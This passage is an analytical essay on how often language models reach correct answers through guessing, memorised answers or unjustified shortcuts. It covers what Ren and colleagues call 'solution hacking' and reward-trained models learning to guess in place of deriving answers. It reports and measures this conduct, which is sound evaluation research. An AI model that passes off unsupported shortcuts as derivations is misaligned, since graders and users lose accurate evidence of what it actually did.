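Increasing the number of possible answers from four to 1,000 cuts β from 0.29 to 0.051, which makes a correct answer more than five times as strong as evidence. Increasing it further to a million has almost no effect, because shortcuts keep the likelihood ratio from exceeding 1/h, which is 20 here. Without shortcuts, that increase would raise the ratio from 1,000 to a million.

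Guessing and shortcuts contribute equally to β when N is (1 − h)/h. For h = 0.05 this is 19 answers, so an examiner who already asks for integers from 0 to 999 has little to gain from a larger range and should look for shortcuts instead. For h = 0.001 it is 999 answers, so a larger range is still worth having. In both cases N should be the effective size. If solvers can guess among a thousand possible answers as if there were only eight, β is still far above the floor set by shortcuts.

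Changing the format can lower h as well as g. Someone given four options can substitute each into an equation to find the one that fits, but can't do this once the options are removed. The table leaves out this second benefit, the reduction in h.

### Evidence from questions with two possible answers

If guessing matters as much as the formula suggests, correct answers to yes-or-no questions should often follow invalid reasoning. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions that each take several facts to answer. For example, answering whether Aristotle used a laptop requires knowing when he lived and when laptops were invented. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), which introduced the set, acknowledges that the yes-or-no format limits the possible outputs, and accepts this to focus on the complexity of the questions.

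*Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) tested Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta, on these questions. The model gave the correct answer in 59% of its solutions, but only 19% of the solutions with correct answers had valid reasoning. GPT-4 judged validity by checking each solution for logical consistency and against supporting facts that come with the questions.

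Multiplying the two figures gives p, the share of all solutions that were valid, as about 11%. Another 48% were false positives. If no valid solution ended in the wrong answer, β is 0.48/0.89, or 0.54, just above the 0.5 that coin-tossing would give. A correct answer is then very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.9.

The 19% is low mainly because this model seldom reasoned validly. With the same β, a solver that reasoned validly half the time would have valid reasoning behind 65% of its correct answers. The answer space also matters a great deal, since with a β of 0.05 this model would have had valid reasoning behind 72% of its correct answers.

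GPT-4's verdicts are imperfect. On 100 of the solutions, they agreed with the researchers' own at a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the estimate of β is robust to a fairly large error. If 40% of the solutions with correct final answers had been valid, more than twice the reported share, β would have been 0.46.

Another kind of two-way choice gives a similar result. Developers train some language models, called generative reward models, to compare two responses to a request, write a critique of them and state which is better. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked both the choices and the critiques on the validation set of HelpSteer3, a collection of such comparisons with critiques by people. When a model chose the better response, its critique was flawed in 26.10%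 of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24% for RM-R1, a specialized model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's introduction gives the range as 20–30%, which is too low for two of these three models.

The paper also lists each model's accuracy on HelpSteer3. If those accuracies are for the same comparisons, they are enough to estimate β, since the team found that a wrong choice almost never came with a sound critique.

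| Solver and task | Correct answers | Invalid reasoning among correct answers | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B on StrategyQA | 59% | 81% | 0.54 |
| RM-R1 on HelpSteer3 | 65% | 44% | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HelpSteer3 | 80% | 34% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3 | 82% | 26% | 0.54 |

The share of correct answers with invalid reasoning varies threefold, but β stays close to one half. Most of the variation therefore comes from how often each model reasons validly, not from how often invalid reasoning reaches the correct answer. A β near one half could result from random guessing when the reasoning fails, or from a mixture of shortcuts, some leading to the right choice and some to the wrong one.

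### Comparisons with larger answer spaces

Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a parallel check on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model. They attribute the difference to the larger number of possible answers in mathematics. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that factor.

One difficulty is that the two tasks judged validity differently. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution. On HelpSteer3, it measured how closely a model's critique resembled a person's, so a model could fail even if it pointed out a real fault that the person hadn't mentioned. In a check on 49 examples, one version of this measure agreed with manual labels on 45. That is good agreement, but some critiques counted as flawed may still have been sound.

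Models that find MATH-500 easy would also have few false positives in almost any format. If a solver validly solves 90% of a set of problems, only about 5% of its correct answers come from invalid reasoning, even if β, the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the correct answer, is 0.5.

Problems that a model seldom solves are therefore a better test. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports a human review of correct answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another small Meta model, gave on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. The reviewers judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of cases, even on problems the model rarely answered correctly. If the model validly solves such a problem once in twenty attempts and 10% of its correct answers are false positives, β is only about 0.006, roughly a ninetieth of the estimate for StrategyQA.

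The two studies used different models, subjects and judges, so we can't attribute all of this difference to the answer space. A cleaner comparison would give the same solver the same questions with and without a list of options, and grade the reasoning by one standard.

### Measuring how often guesses succeed

To find out how much of a model's success over many attempts could be explained by repeated guessing, Yona and colleagues simulated a guesser that ignores the question. It submitted the most common answers from the training set to every test problem, in order of frequency. The 73% for MATH is the chance that at least one of 1,000 guesses is right, and the chance for a single guess is lower. The figure comes from only 128 problems, so its margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

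For roughly the first hundred guesses, a cruder guesser that counted 1, 2, 3 and so on did about as well as one based on the training set. After that it fell behind, because it never guessed fractions or negative numbers.

To find out what a model adds to guessing, the team rescaled its score with

(model's score − guesser's score) / (1 − guesser's score).

This rescaling is the old correction for guessing, but it uses a measured guess rate instead of one over the number of options. Llama-3-70B had a correct answer among 1,000 attempts on 97% of the MATH problems. The fixed list's score of 73% is the guess rate, so the rescaled score is (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or 0.89. A negative score means the model did worse than the fixed list, which happened with all eight models in the older, weaker Pythia family.

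The researchers read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model reached the correct answer, and they found wrong reasoning in nine. One problem was about two cyclists, Josh and Mike, who start 13 miles apart and ride toward each other until they meet. Josh rides for twice as long as Mike at four-fifths of Mike's speed, so he covers 8/5 of Mike's distance. Together they cover 13/5 of Mike's distance, so Mike rides 13 ÷ (13/5) = 5 miles. The model derived 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which is the correct answer, although 10 = 4x gives x = 2.5. The number 5 is also the fifth most common answer in the training set. Ten solutions are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they support the suspicion that a model that can't beat a fixed list of answers is mostly guessing.

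A fixed list ignores the question, so it misses any clues in the wording. For multiple-choice questions, an examiner can instead hide the question and show only the options. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) used this approach with the language model Gopher, where the guess was the option to which Gopher assigned the highest probability as text. If such guesses beat random choice, something in the options gives the answer away. Two simpler strategies, choosing the longest option and choosing the most common label in the training data, did about as well as chance, so testing only those could have made a question set look harder to guess than it was.

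The most direct way to measure how easily an answer can be guessed is to show the solver the whole question and ask for an answer with no working. An examiner can then remove the question if, say, at least one of eight such guesses is right. If the guesses are independent and each is right with probability g, the chance of removal is 1 − (1 − g)⁸. This is 99.6% when g is 0.5 and 90% when g is 0.25, but only 34% at 0.05 and 8% at 0.01, so the filter misses most questions that are only somewhat guessable. It would be weaker than these figures suggest if the solver kept giving the same answer, because eight identical guesses provide no more information than one.

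A correct answer given without working may come from memory or quick mental calculation instead of a guess, so this kind of probe also picks up some shortcuts. That helps someone who wants to remove unsuitable questions, but it means the success rate is not a clean estimate of g.

### Writing questions that are hard to guess

Examiners can also design a test so that its answers are hard to guess. The research group Epoch AI tried to do this with FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems by professional mathematicians. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explain in *FrontierMath* that the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and that a solver who hasn't done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. Reviewers checked each problem for this, and also that shortcuts and pattern matching generally couldn't replace real understanding.

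If β as a whole is under 1%, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio above 100. Whether that is enough evidence of a valid solution depends on how often the solver finds one. When the group announced the benchmark in November 2024, none of the six leading models it tested scored above 2%. A solver that validly solved 1% of the problems and guessed at the rest with a 1% success rate would have scored almost exactly 2%, and half of its correct answers would have been guesses. If a solver scored 90% with the same success rate on its guesses, only about one in a thousand of its correct answers would be a guess.

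Reviewers judged whether problems met the 1% target by reading them. Confirming it by experiment would take many guesses for a single problem. Even 300 wrong guesses in a row would leave some doubt, because a problem with a guess rate of exactly 1% would be guessed wrong 300 times in a row about 5% of the time. By the same standard, eight wrong guesses in a row rule out only guess rates above about 31%.

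Companies that collect training questions by the million can't have an expert review each one, so they filter by type. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter of this kind for a pool that started with more than a million questions in mathematics and science. It removed six types of question:

- Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, such as whether 2,047 is prime.
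- Questions whose wording supplies a short list of candidates. One that asks whether a series converges absolutely, converges conditionally or diverges has three possible answers, even with no lettered options.
- Questions where the thing asked for can take only a few values, such as the rank of a matrix.
- Questions whose reference answer is unusually frequent in the whole pool, such as 0, 1 or π.
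- Questions that a solver can answer by reciting a definition or formula from memory.
- Questions that accidentally reveal the answer or make it trivial, for example by stating the value of a sum as a hint and then asking for it.

The first four types have a high guess rate. The last two are shortcuts, since a solver who recites a formula isn't guessing. The filter therefore lowers h as well as g. Reflection AI wanted to remove all six because a model that earns rewards on such questions can learn to guess in its reasoning instead of deriving the answer.

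The types aren't always easy to tell apart. Elsewhere in the report, Reflection AI describes turning forum posts into questions with short answers. In its example, a request to derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk becomes a question about what that moment of inertia is. Many physics students could recite the answer, ½MR², so the new question appears to belong to the fifth type.

Filtering out problems with frequent answers removes some good questions. On the imaginary test above, removing every problem whose answer is 0, 1 or 2 would cut the success rate of the best fixed guess from 12% to 0.1%, but it would also discard 30% of the problems. Many of those could have needed a long derivation.

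Another option is to keep the problem and change what it asks for. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that developers sometimes turn multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones instead of discarding them. Similarly, if a question asks for the remainder after division by 7, an examiner can ask for the remainder after division by 1,000 instead. This makes guessing harder only if the new remainders are well spread. If the number being divided is always a multiple of 500, the only possible answers are 0 and 500, and guessing becomes easier.

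The checker also has to enforce the limit of one answer. If it accepts any response that contains the reference answer, a solver can list ten candidates and be marked correct if any of them is right. Reflection AI removed questions that asked for several answers at once, and limited most of its model's final answers to 200 characters, partly to stop this kind of hedging. But 200 characters can still hold dozens of small integers, so the checker must also reject any response with more than one final answer.

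## Shortcuts that reach the right answer without a derivation

In a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a snail must cross a board with 2,023 columns, where hidden monsters send it back to the start. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. Trying one column after another takes at most 2,023 attempts. The answer is 3, which a solver guessing uniformly from 1 to 2,023 would almost never hit. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the Google model was given the problem ten times and answered 3 four times, with completely wrong reasoning each time. In its solutions, the snail tries two adjacent columns and is then supposedly guaranteed to succeed on some unspecified third attempt, but some arrangements of monsters defeat this plan.

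None of the ten solutions was valid, but four had the correct answer, so the estimate of β for this problem is 0.4. With only ten attempts, β could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7, but even the low end is hundreds of times the rate of blind guessing. Nearly all of β here is therefore the shortcut rate h. The problem was public before the cutoff for the model's training data, so the model may have reproduced the answer, 3, from that data.

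A solver can also guess the answer rather than remember it. A post in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, from a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, relays the mathematician Daniel Litt's point that guessing the answer to a hard question can be much easier than proving the guess. The guesser only has to pick the most likely answer, without ruling out every alternative as a proof must. The post compares writing questions for FrontierMath to inventing an amazing compression algorithm, because a single number has to stand for a large amount of correct reasoning.

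### Six common routes

Solvers often extrapolate from small cases. In one problem used by Mang and colleagues, each row of a triangle of numbers begins and ends with 1, and every other entry is 1 more than the sum of the two above it. The task is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2,023. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet found that the sums of rows 1 and 21 have the same last digit, and asserted without proof that the digits repeat. They do repeat, because the sum of row n is twice the previous sum plus n − 2. The last digit of each sum therefore depends only on the last digits of the previous sum and of n, and at row 21 the sum and n have the same last digits as at row 1.

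The same habit fails on a well-known problem about points on a circle. If we join every pair of points with a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same place inside the circle, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but 31 regions for six.

A solver can also assume that the answer lies at the symmetric case. Suppose x and y are at least 0 and add up to 2, and the solver assumes that x² + y² takes its extreme value when x = y. This gives 2, which is correct if the question asks for the minimum but wrong if it asks for the maximum, which is 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the person who wrote one unsolved problem thinks models fail on it because they assume something plausible that they would have found to be subtly false if they had tried to prove it.

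A solver can also find the answer numerically. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... is about 1.644934, which someone who knows the decimals of π²/6 will recognize. The match is strong evidence for the answer but doesn't prove it.

Recalling a formula and checking it on small cases is a similar shortcut. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to find the longest possible tour of 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model wrote that the maximum for 2m points "is known to be" 2m² − 2m + 2, checked the formula for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted m = 519. These checks could have exposed a misremembered formula, but they don't rule out a longer tour of 1,038 points.

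Sometimes a solver proposes an answer and checks only some of the conditions. In another problem that Mang's team used, the task is to find how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude 4 Sonnet found one pair by trial, tried a few others that failed, and concluded that there was only one. The answer is right, but the solution omits the harder part, which is proving that no other pair works. A proof can use the fact that u + v is at least 2√(uv), with equality only when u = v. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is never less than 32ab, and that the two sides are equal only at a = 1/2, b = 1.

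Finally, a solver can recall the answer. One physics problem requires the solver to use the law of elasticity to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. One model got stuck on the tension, wrote that it had seen before that the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification.

A proof that correctly applies a published theorem is valid even if the solver looked the theorem up, but it is weaker evidence that the solver could have managed without it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no earlier model had solved. The model appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

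### A taxonomy of 131 false positives

Mang and colleagues sorted 131 false positives by type, all from a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained by rewarding correct final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the categories, and four human annotators checked and applied them.

| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Replacing log(x²) with 2 log x without first restricting x to positive numbers |
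| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Finding a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, when the question asks for numerator plus denominator |
| Overgeneralization | 21 | Testing a few small values and declaring that there are no other solutions |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Deriving x = −827 from a wrong equation, then writing the correct x = 73 |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be |
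| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Losing the imaginary part of a number when the question asks only for the real part |

Three of these types match the routes above fairly closely: overgeneralization, unverified assumptions and miracle steps, which are jumps to a correct expression that the earlier steps don't support. Together they account for 60 of the 131 cases, or 46%. In most of the others, the solver left out a condition, made a harmless error or was lucky.

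The 9/20 example also shows how a question's format can create coincidences. Contest authors often ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator to turn a fraction into an integer. But 14 different lowest-terms fractions between 0 and 1 give a sum of 29, and a solver who reaches any of them gets the mark.

### Do miracle steps come from memory?

To find out how a model could jump to the right answer, Mang's team made it answer without any working. They used beam search, a procedure that tracks the most probable outputs, to list its 64 likeliest answers to each problem. The list contained the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Sixty-four different random guesses between 0 and 999 would include it 6.4% of the time. The list contained the correct answer for 83% of problems where the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other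 kinds of false positive.

The team concluded that memorization during training was a likely contributor, mostly by arguing against the alternatives. The model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level problems in a single attempt even when it could write out its reasoning, so the problems weren't simple. The answer spaces were also large. The correct answer appeared at comparable rates on OlympiadBench, where answers include functions and algebraic expressions, and on AIME, where they are integers. If rough approximation were the main explanation, the rate should have been much lower on OlympiadBench.

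The published candidate lists give some reason to doubt the argument against approximation. One AIME problem asks how many pile sizes, up to 2,024 tokens, let the second player in a game force a win. The answer is 809, about two-fifths of 2,024. The model's other candidates include 1,012, 675, 506 and 404, roughly a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of 2,024. In another problem, the circle around a triangle has radius 13 and the answer is 468. Of the 13 candidates shown, 12 are multiples of 13. These lists are what one would expect from a solver that guesses from clues in the question, and a model that simply remembered the answers would be unlikely to produce them.

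The contrast between 83% and 63% is also inconclusive. If the two percentages come from about as many cases as the taxonomy (21 and 110), the gap is only about two standard errors. The same gap would appear whenever the model can reach the answer without its written reasoning, whether from memory or by informed guessing. Mang and colleagues call the link to memorization correlational. Repeating the probe on problems written after the model's training would be a better test, since the model couldn't have memorized those answers.

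Whether the model remembered the answer or made an informed guess hardly matters for judging a written solution, because in both cases it has the answer before it has a derivation. The distinction matters more for predicting how the model will do on new problems, where informed guessing may still work but memory won't.

### Leading models on 32 chosen problems

The team also tested four stronger models on a challenge set of 32 problems. The small model had answered each problem correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a valid solution. People graded one response per problem from each stronger model. The last column below is calculated from the published counts, assuming that their denominators are the numbers of correct answers and that no valid solution ended in a wrong answer.

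| Model | Correct answers | False positives | False positive rate | Derived β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% | 0.62 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 42% | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% | 0.63 |

The false positive rates differ by a factor of more than three, but the estimates of β are all around 0.6. GPT-5 looks better mainly because it found more valid solutions. When it failed to find one, it still reached the correct answer about as often as the others, although seven invalid solutions are too few to be sure.

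A β of 0.6 is higher than the 0.5 chance of guessing a coin toss. The team chose these 32 problems because invalid reasoning had reached their answers, so this value isn't typical of mathematics problems. The results do show that some problems have shortcuts that work for many different solvers. The figures for o4-mini may be too harsh, since it tended to write very brief solutions that the annotators found hard to assess.

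### Solution hacking

Ren and colleagues give a name, solution hacking, to reaching the correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the ability a problem is meant to test. They apply three tests:

- Whether the shortcut replaces an essential step. Guessing an incidental value along the way doesn't count.
- Whether it bypasses the ability in question instead of exercising it in an unusual way.
- Whether the reasoning establishes the answer, or only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

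Under this definition, the same technique can be legitimate in one solution and a hack in another. In a legitimate chemistry solution, a model had to identify a metal salt, and first derived an equation linking the mass of the metal to the mass of the rest of the compound. It then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to rule out other candidates. In a chemistry solution that was a hack, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that this was 81% thallium, and stopped. It could have ruled out the carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%) with a line of arithmetic, but it never did so.

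Some models take shortcuts openly. One wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer and checking it.

### Six consecutive primes

The main mathematical example in Ren and colleagues' paper is a harder case than they suggest. The problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is N. A model calculated that the sixth root of N is about 200,162, tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one product equaled N. The paper classifies this as a hack on all three tests.

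It doesn't meet the third. The paper's objection is that the search verifies only that the candidate matches the product, but that is all that remains to be shown once the six numbers are known to be consecutive primes. No other set of primes can work, because every whole number has only one prime factorization. The choice of where to search is also justified, because the sixth root of a product of six different numbers lies between the smallest and the largest. If the primality tests were correct, the solution is valid.

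The first two tests depend on what the examiner wanted. If the problem was meant to elicit some number-theoretic derivation, which the paper doesn't describe, the examiner learns little from the search about the model's ability to produce it. But that is no reason to doubt the solution. The same is true of two FrontierMath problems by Jay Pantone. Epoch AI reports that he judged the models' solutions valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

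A guess followed by a check can be a valid solution when the check fully proves the answer. For example, a solver can find the factors of a number or the roots of a quadratic equation by any means, including luck, and then prove them correct by multiplication or substitution. But if a problem asks for a minimum or for the number of solutions, giving one example is never enough to prove the answer, so a guess and a check are only part of a solution.

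### How often models take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues used a panel of language models to measure hacking. The panel caught only 61% of the hacks that experts had confirmed. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to contest problems, and 37.4% to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, although the paper defines a hack as having a correct answer.

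Some of the rise comes from the choice of models. The textbook figure covers only leading models, while the other two pool eleven models, including the much weaker GPT-4.1. With only the strongest current version from each family, the figures are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. The rise is still steep, which makes sense because a solver that can derive the answer has less need for a shortcut.

Shortcuts also succeed more often in some subjects than in others. On hard problems, the original study's three strongest models reached the correct answer in 34% of their hacked solutions in mathematics, 32% in chemistry, and 14% in physics (calculated from the paper's accuracy figures). In physics, the models mostly asserted formulas, which were usually wrong.

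On the contest and Humanity's Last Exam problems together, hacked solutions produced from 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of a model's correct answers. Judging the strength of the evidence from these shares also requires knowing how often each model takes shortcuts. Suppose that Claude Opus 4.7 writes 1,000 solutions. At the published rates, 209 are hacked and 791 are clean, meaning that the judges found no hack. The answer is correct in 89 of the hacked solutions (43%) and 331 of the clean ones (42%). A correct answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.98 in favor of a clean solution, so it is practically no evidence of whether the model took a shortcut.

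The last two columns of this table are derived from the paper's results.

| Model | Hacked, all solutions | Hacked, correct answers | Likelihood ratio, clean to hacked | Rough β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 21.2% | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.1% | 8.2% | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% | 44.1% | 1.9 | 0.05 |

For all eleven models the ratio lies between about 0.9 and 2.5. Random mistakes by the judges would pull it toward 1, so the true ratios may be somewhat larger.

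These ratios differ from 1/β, which compares valid solutions with all invalid ones, including honest derivations that contain a mistake. Clean solutions can contain such mistakes too. Of Claude's 791 clean solutions, 460 have wrong answers, which lowers the clean group's success rate.

The last column gives a rough estimate of β by counting every clean solution with a correct answer as valid and all others as invalid. For Claude, 89 of the 669 solutions counted as invalid have the correct answer, so β is 0.13 and the likelihood ratio is about 7.5. A correct answer is therefore fairly good evidence that Claude's solution is valid, because it rules out most of the honest failures, though it gives no evidence of whether Claude took a shortcut.

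Of the three models, GPT-4.1 has the lowest β but the largest share of hacked solutions among its correct answers. Its hacked solutions reach the correct answer about 7% of the time, half as often as its clean ones, but they make up 60% of all its solutions.

This β could be too high or too low, because the judges miss some hacks and, as the six-primes case shows, flag some valid solutions. Clean solutions can also contain errors. When the team ran a program that looks for incorrect steps on solutions with correct answers, it found faults in 53.0% of the clean ones and none in 14.7% of the hacked ones.

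### Telling models not to take shortcuts

If shortcuts inflate scores, forbidding them should lower the scores. Ren and colleagues tested four prompts on the three models from their judging panel, using hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The ban-list prompt names the forbidden strategies. The necessity prompt tells the model that a correct value earns nothing unless the reasoning proves that it is the only possible one. The guardrail prompt is similar but allows an exhaustive search when that is the proper method. The pre-commit prompt makes the model name its method before starting and then label each key step as derived or guessed. All four let the model state that it can't solve the problem rigorously.

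| Prompt | Correct | Correct and clean | Hacked | Abstained | Rough β (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% | 0.10 |
| Ban-list | 38.3% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 13.2% | 0.05 |
| Necessity | 37.6% | 34.1% | 9.6% | 16.5% | 0.05 |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% | 0.07 |
| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% | 0.03 |

With the ban-list, accuracy fell by 3.2 points while the share of solutions that were both correct and clean stayed the same, so the lost points had come from hacks. A correct answer also became stronger evidence, because models abstained on many problems where they would otherwise have guessed. The pre-commit prompt reduced β the most, but 3.4 of the 8.2 points of accuracy it removed came from clean solutions.

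The paper argues that if the models had been able to derive the hacked answers, forbidding shortcuts would have produced more clean solutions. This is reasonable for the hardest problems but doesn't hold everywhere. On contest mathematics, the necessity prompt raised the share of correct and clean solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that the models had sometimes taken shortcuts on problems they could solve properly. On physics, the pre-commit prompt cut the share from 26.7% to 20.9%, so models also abstained on problems they could have solved. If the total stays flat, both effects could still be present and offset each other.

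### Unintended rules in grid puzzles

Shortcuts can matter even when the number of possible answers is very large. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids in this family of puzzles can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell can be one of ten colors, so there are 10⁹⁰⁰ possible grids of the full size.

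Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models for the rule as well as the grid. They gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3 as text, with numbers for the colors. About 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or wasn't the one the designers intended. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people, who saw the puzzles as images. The comparison with people is approximate because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids.

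In one puzzle, the new grid is a row of colors and the answer is the color in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colors that appear least often, sort them by their code numbers and take the one with the second-smallest number. This rule fits every example and gives the correct answer, but the code numbers are arbitrary, so renumbering the colors could break it. The answer is a single square with only ten possible colors, so some of these puzzles are much easier to guess than the maximum grid size suggests.

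The published figures give a lower bound on β for o3, if we count any rule other than the intended one as invalid. o3 got 75.6% of the grids right. It did so with an unintended or incorrect rule on about 20% of all puzzles, and with the intended rule on at most 55%. That leaves at most 45% of puzzles where it lacked the intended rule, and it got at least 20/45 of those right. So β is at least about 0.45, close to the estimates for yes-or-no questions. A rule that fits all the examples already agrees with the intended rule on several grids, and it will often agree on one more.

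But it is harsh to call an unintended rule invalid, because the puzzle's examples fit more than one rule. Beger and colleagues say explicitly that they don't consider such rules incorrect. Still, a model that uses one may not have grasped the idea the puzzle was designed to test, and may not recognize it in a different form.

Grid accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When o3 received the puzzles as images and could run its own code, it produced the intended rule for 40.0% of them but the correct grid for only 29.2%. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* used a second model to score the reasoning in three attempts at each of 160 ConceptARC puzzles. In 38% of attempts, either sound reasoning led to a wrong grid or flawed reasoning led to a correct one. Because that figure includes both cases, it can't be used as a false positive rate.

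## How often correct answers come with valid solutions

In 2025, two research teams had people with contest experience read the solutions that language models gave with their correct answers to competition problems. One team found that roughly nine in ten of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers came with valid solutions. The other found that only half did for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. These rates depend on the problems, instructions and graders as well as the models.

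To measure how often correct answers come with valid solutions, graders have to read solutions to the same problems whose answers were checked. Many comparisons of answers and proofs don't do this. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) tested ten models, mostly from 2025, on 200 proof problems. The best model solved no more than 60%, and DeepSeek-R1 solved under 20%, although such models do very well on AIME. But the proof problems had no final answers to check, so we can't infer from these results how many correct AIME answers came from bad reasoning.

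### Answers and proofs in the Open Proof Corpus

The Open Proof Corpus (Dekoninck et al., June 2025) used 112 problems from AIME, the Brown and Stanford contests, and the Harvard-MIT contest, all of which are normally marked on answers alone. The prompt asked for a complete proof and invited the model to flag any uncertain steps. If a solution had the wrong answer, the researchers generated another, so the judges read only solutions with correct answers, 438 in all. Multiplying the share of valid proofs by the model's usual accuracy gives the share of problems with both a correct answer and a valid proof.

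Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8 percentage points and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30, although the two had similar accuracy on final answers. Dekoninck and colleagues also write that only 59.5% of o3's "answers" contained a correct proof, which could mean 59.5% of all problems or of correct answers.

The size of the drop makes it much more likely that 59.5% is a share of all problems than a share of correct answers. If it were a share of correct answers, o3 would have lost 40.5% of its score, and a drop of almost 30 points would mean its accuracy was only about 73%. That is low for one of the strongest models of the time on these contests. If 59.5% is a share of all problems, o3's accuracy was about 89%, and about two-thirds of its correct answers had valid proofs. If Gemini had the same accuracy, about 91% of its correct answers would have had valid proofs.

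These figures give a rough β of 0.7 for o3 and 0.4 for Gemini. Even for Gemini, a correct answer was only modest evidence of a valid proof, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Most of Gemini's correct answers came with valid proofs, mainly because it wrote valid proofs for about 81% of all the problems.

Some of Gemini's apparent false positives may be grading mistakes. The team estimated that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, based on how often two judges disagreed. If judges were equally likely to fail a valid proof and pass an invalid one, an observed false positive rate of 9% would mean a true rate between 4% and 5%. The same correction would lower o3's rate only from 33% to about 31%.

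On each of the four contests, at least 92.6% of the best model's proofs were valid, and on the Brown contest all of them were. So on problems of this kind, a strong model that tries to write a full proof can nearly always justify its correct answers.

### "Right Is Not Enough" and a β of 0.67

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found a much larger gap in the same month. They took 146 problems with final answers from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the high-school olympiad section of Nvidia's OpenMathReasoning dataset. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B generated the solutions. Mathematics graduate students with contest experience graded them in three rounds, with a different grader in each, and accepted a solution only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

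The models answered 117 of the 146 problems correctly (80.1%), and 58 of those 117 answers (49.6%) had sound reasoning. The paper's introduction could be taken to mean that only 39.7% of the correct answers had sound reasoning, but the detailed results show that this figure is a percentage of all 146 problems.

The other 59 correct answers were false positives. There were 88 invalid solutions, so β is 59/88, or 0.67. (If 39.7% had been a share of the correct answers, β would have been about 0.71.) The next table gives the same calculation for each source, with the last three columns derived from the published percentages.

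| Source | Problems | Correct answers | With sound reasoning | False positive rate | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 | 46% | 0.77 |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 | 100% | 0.42 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 | 42% | 0.85 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 50% | 0.67 |

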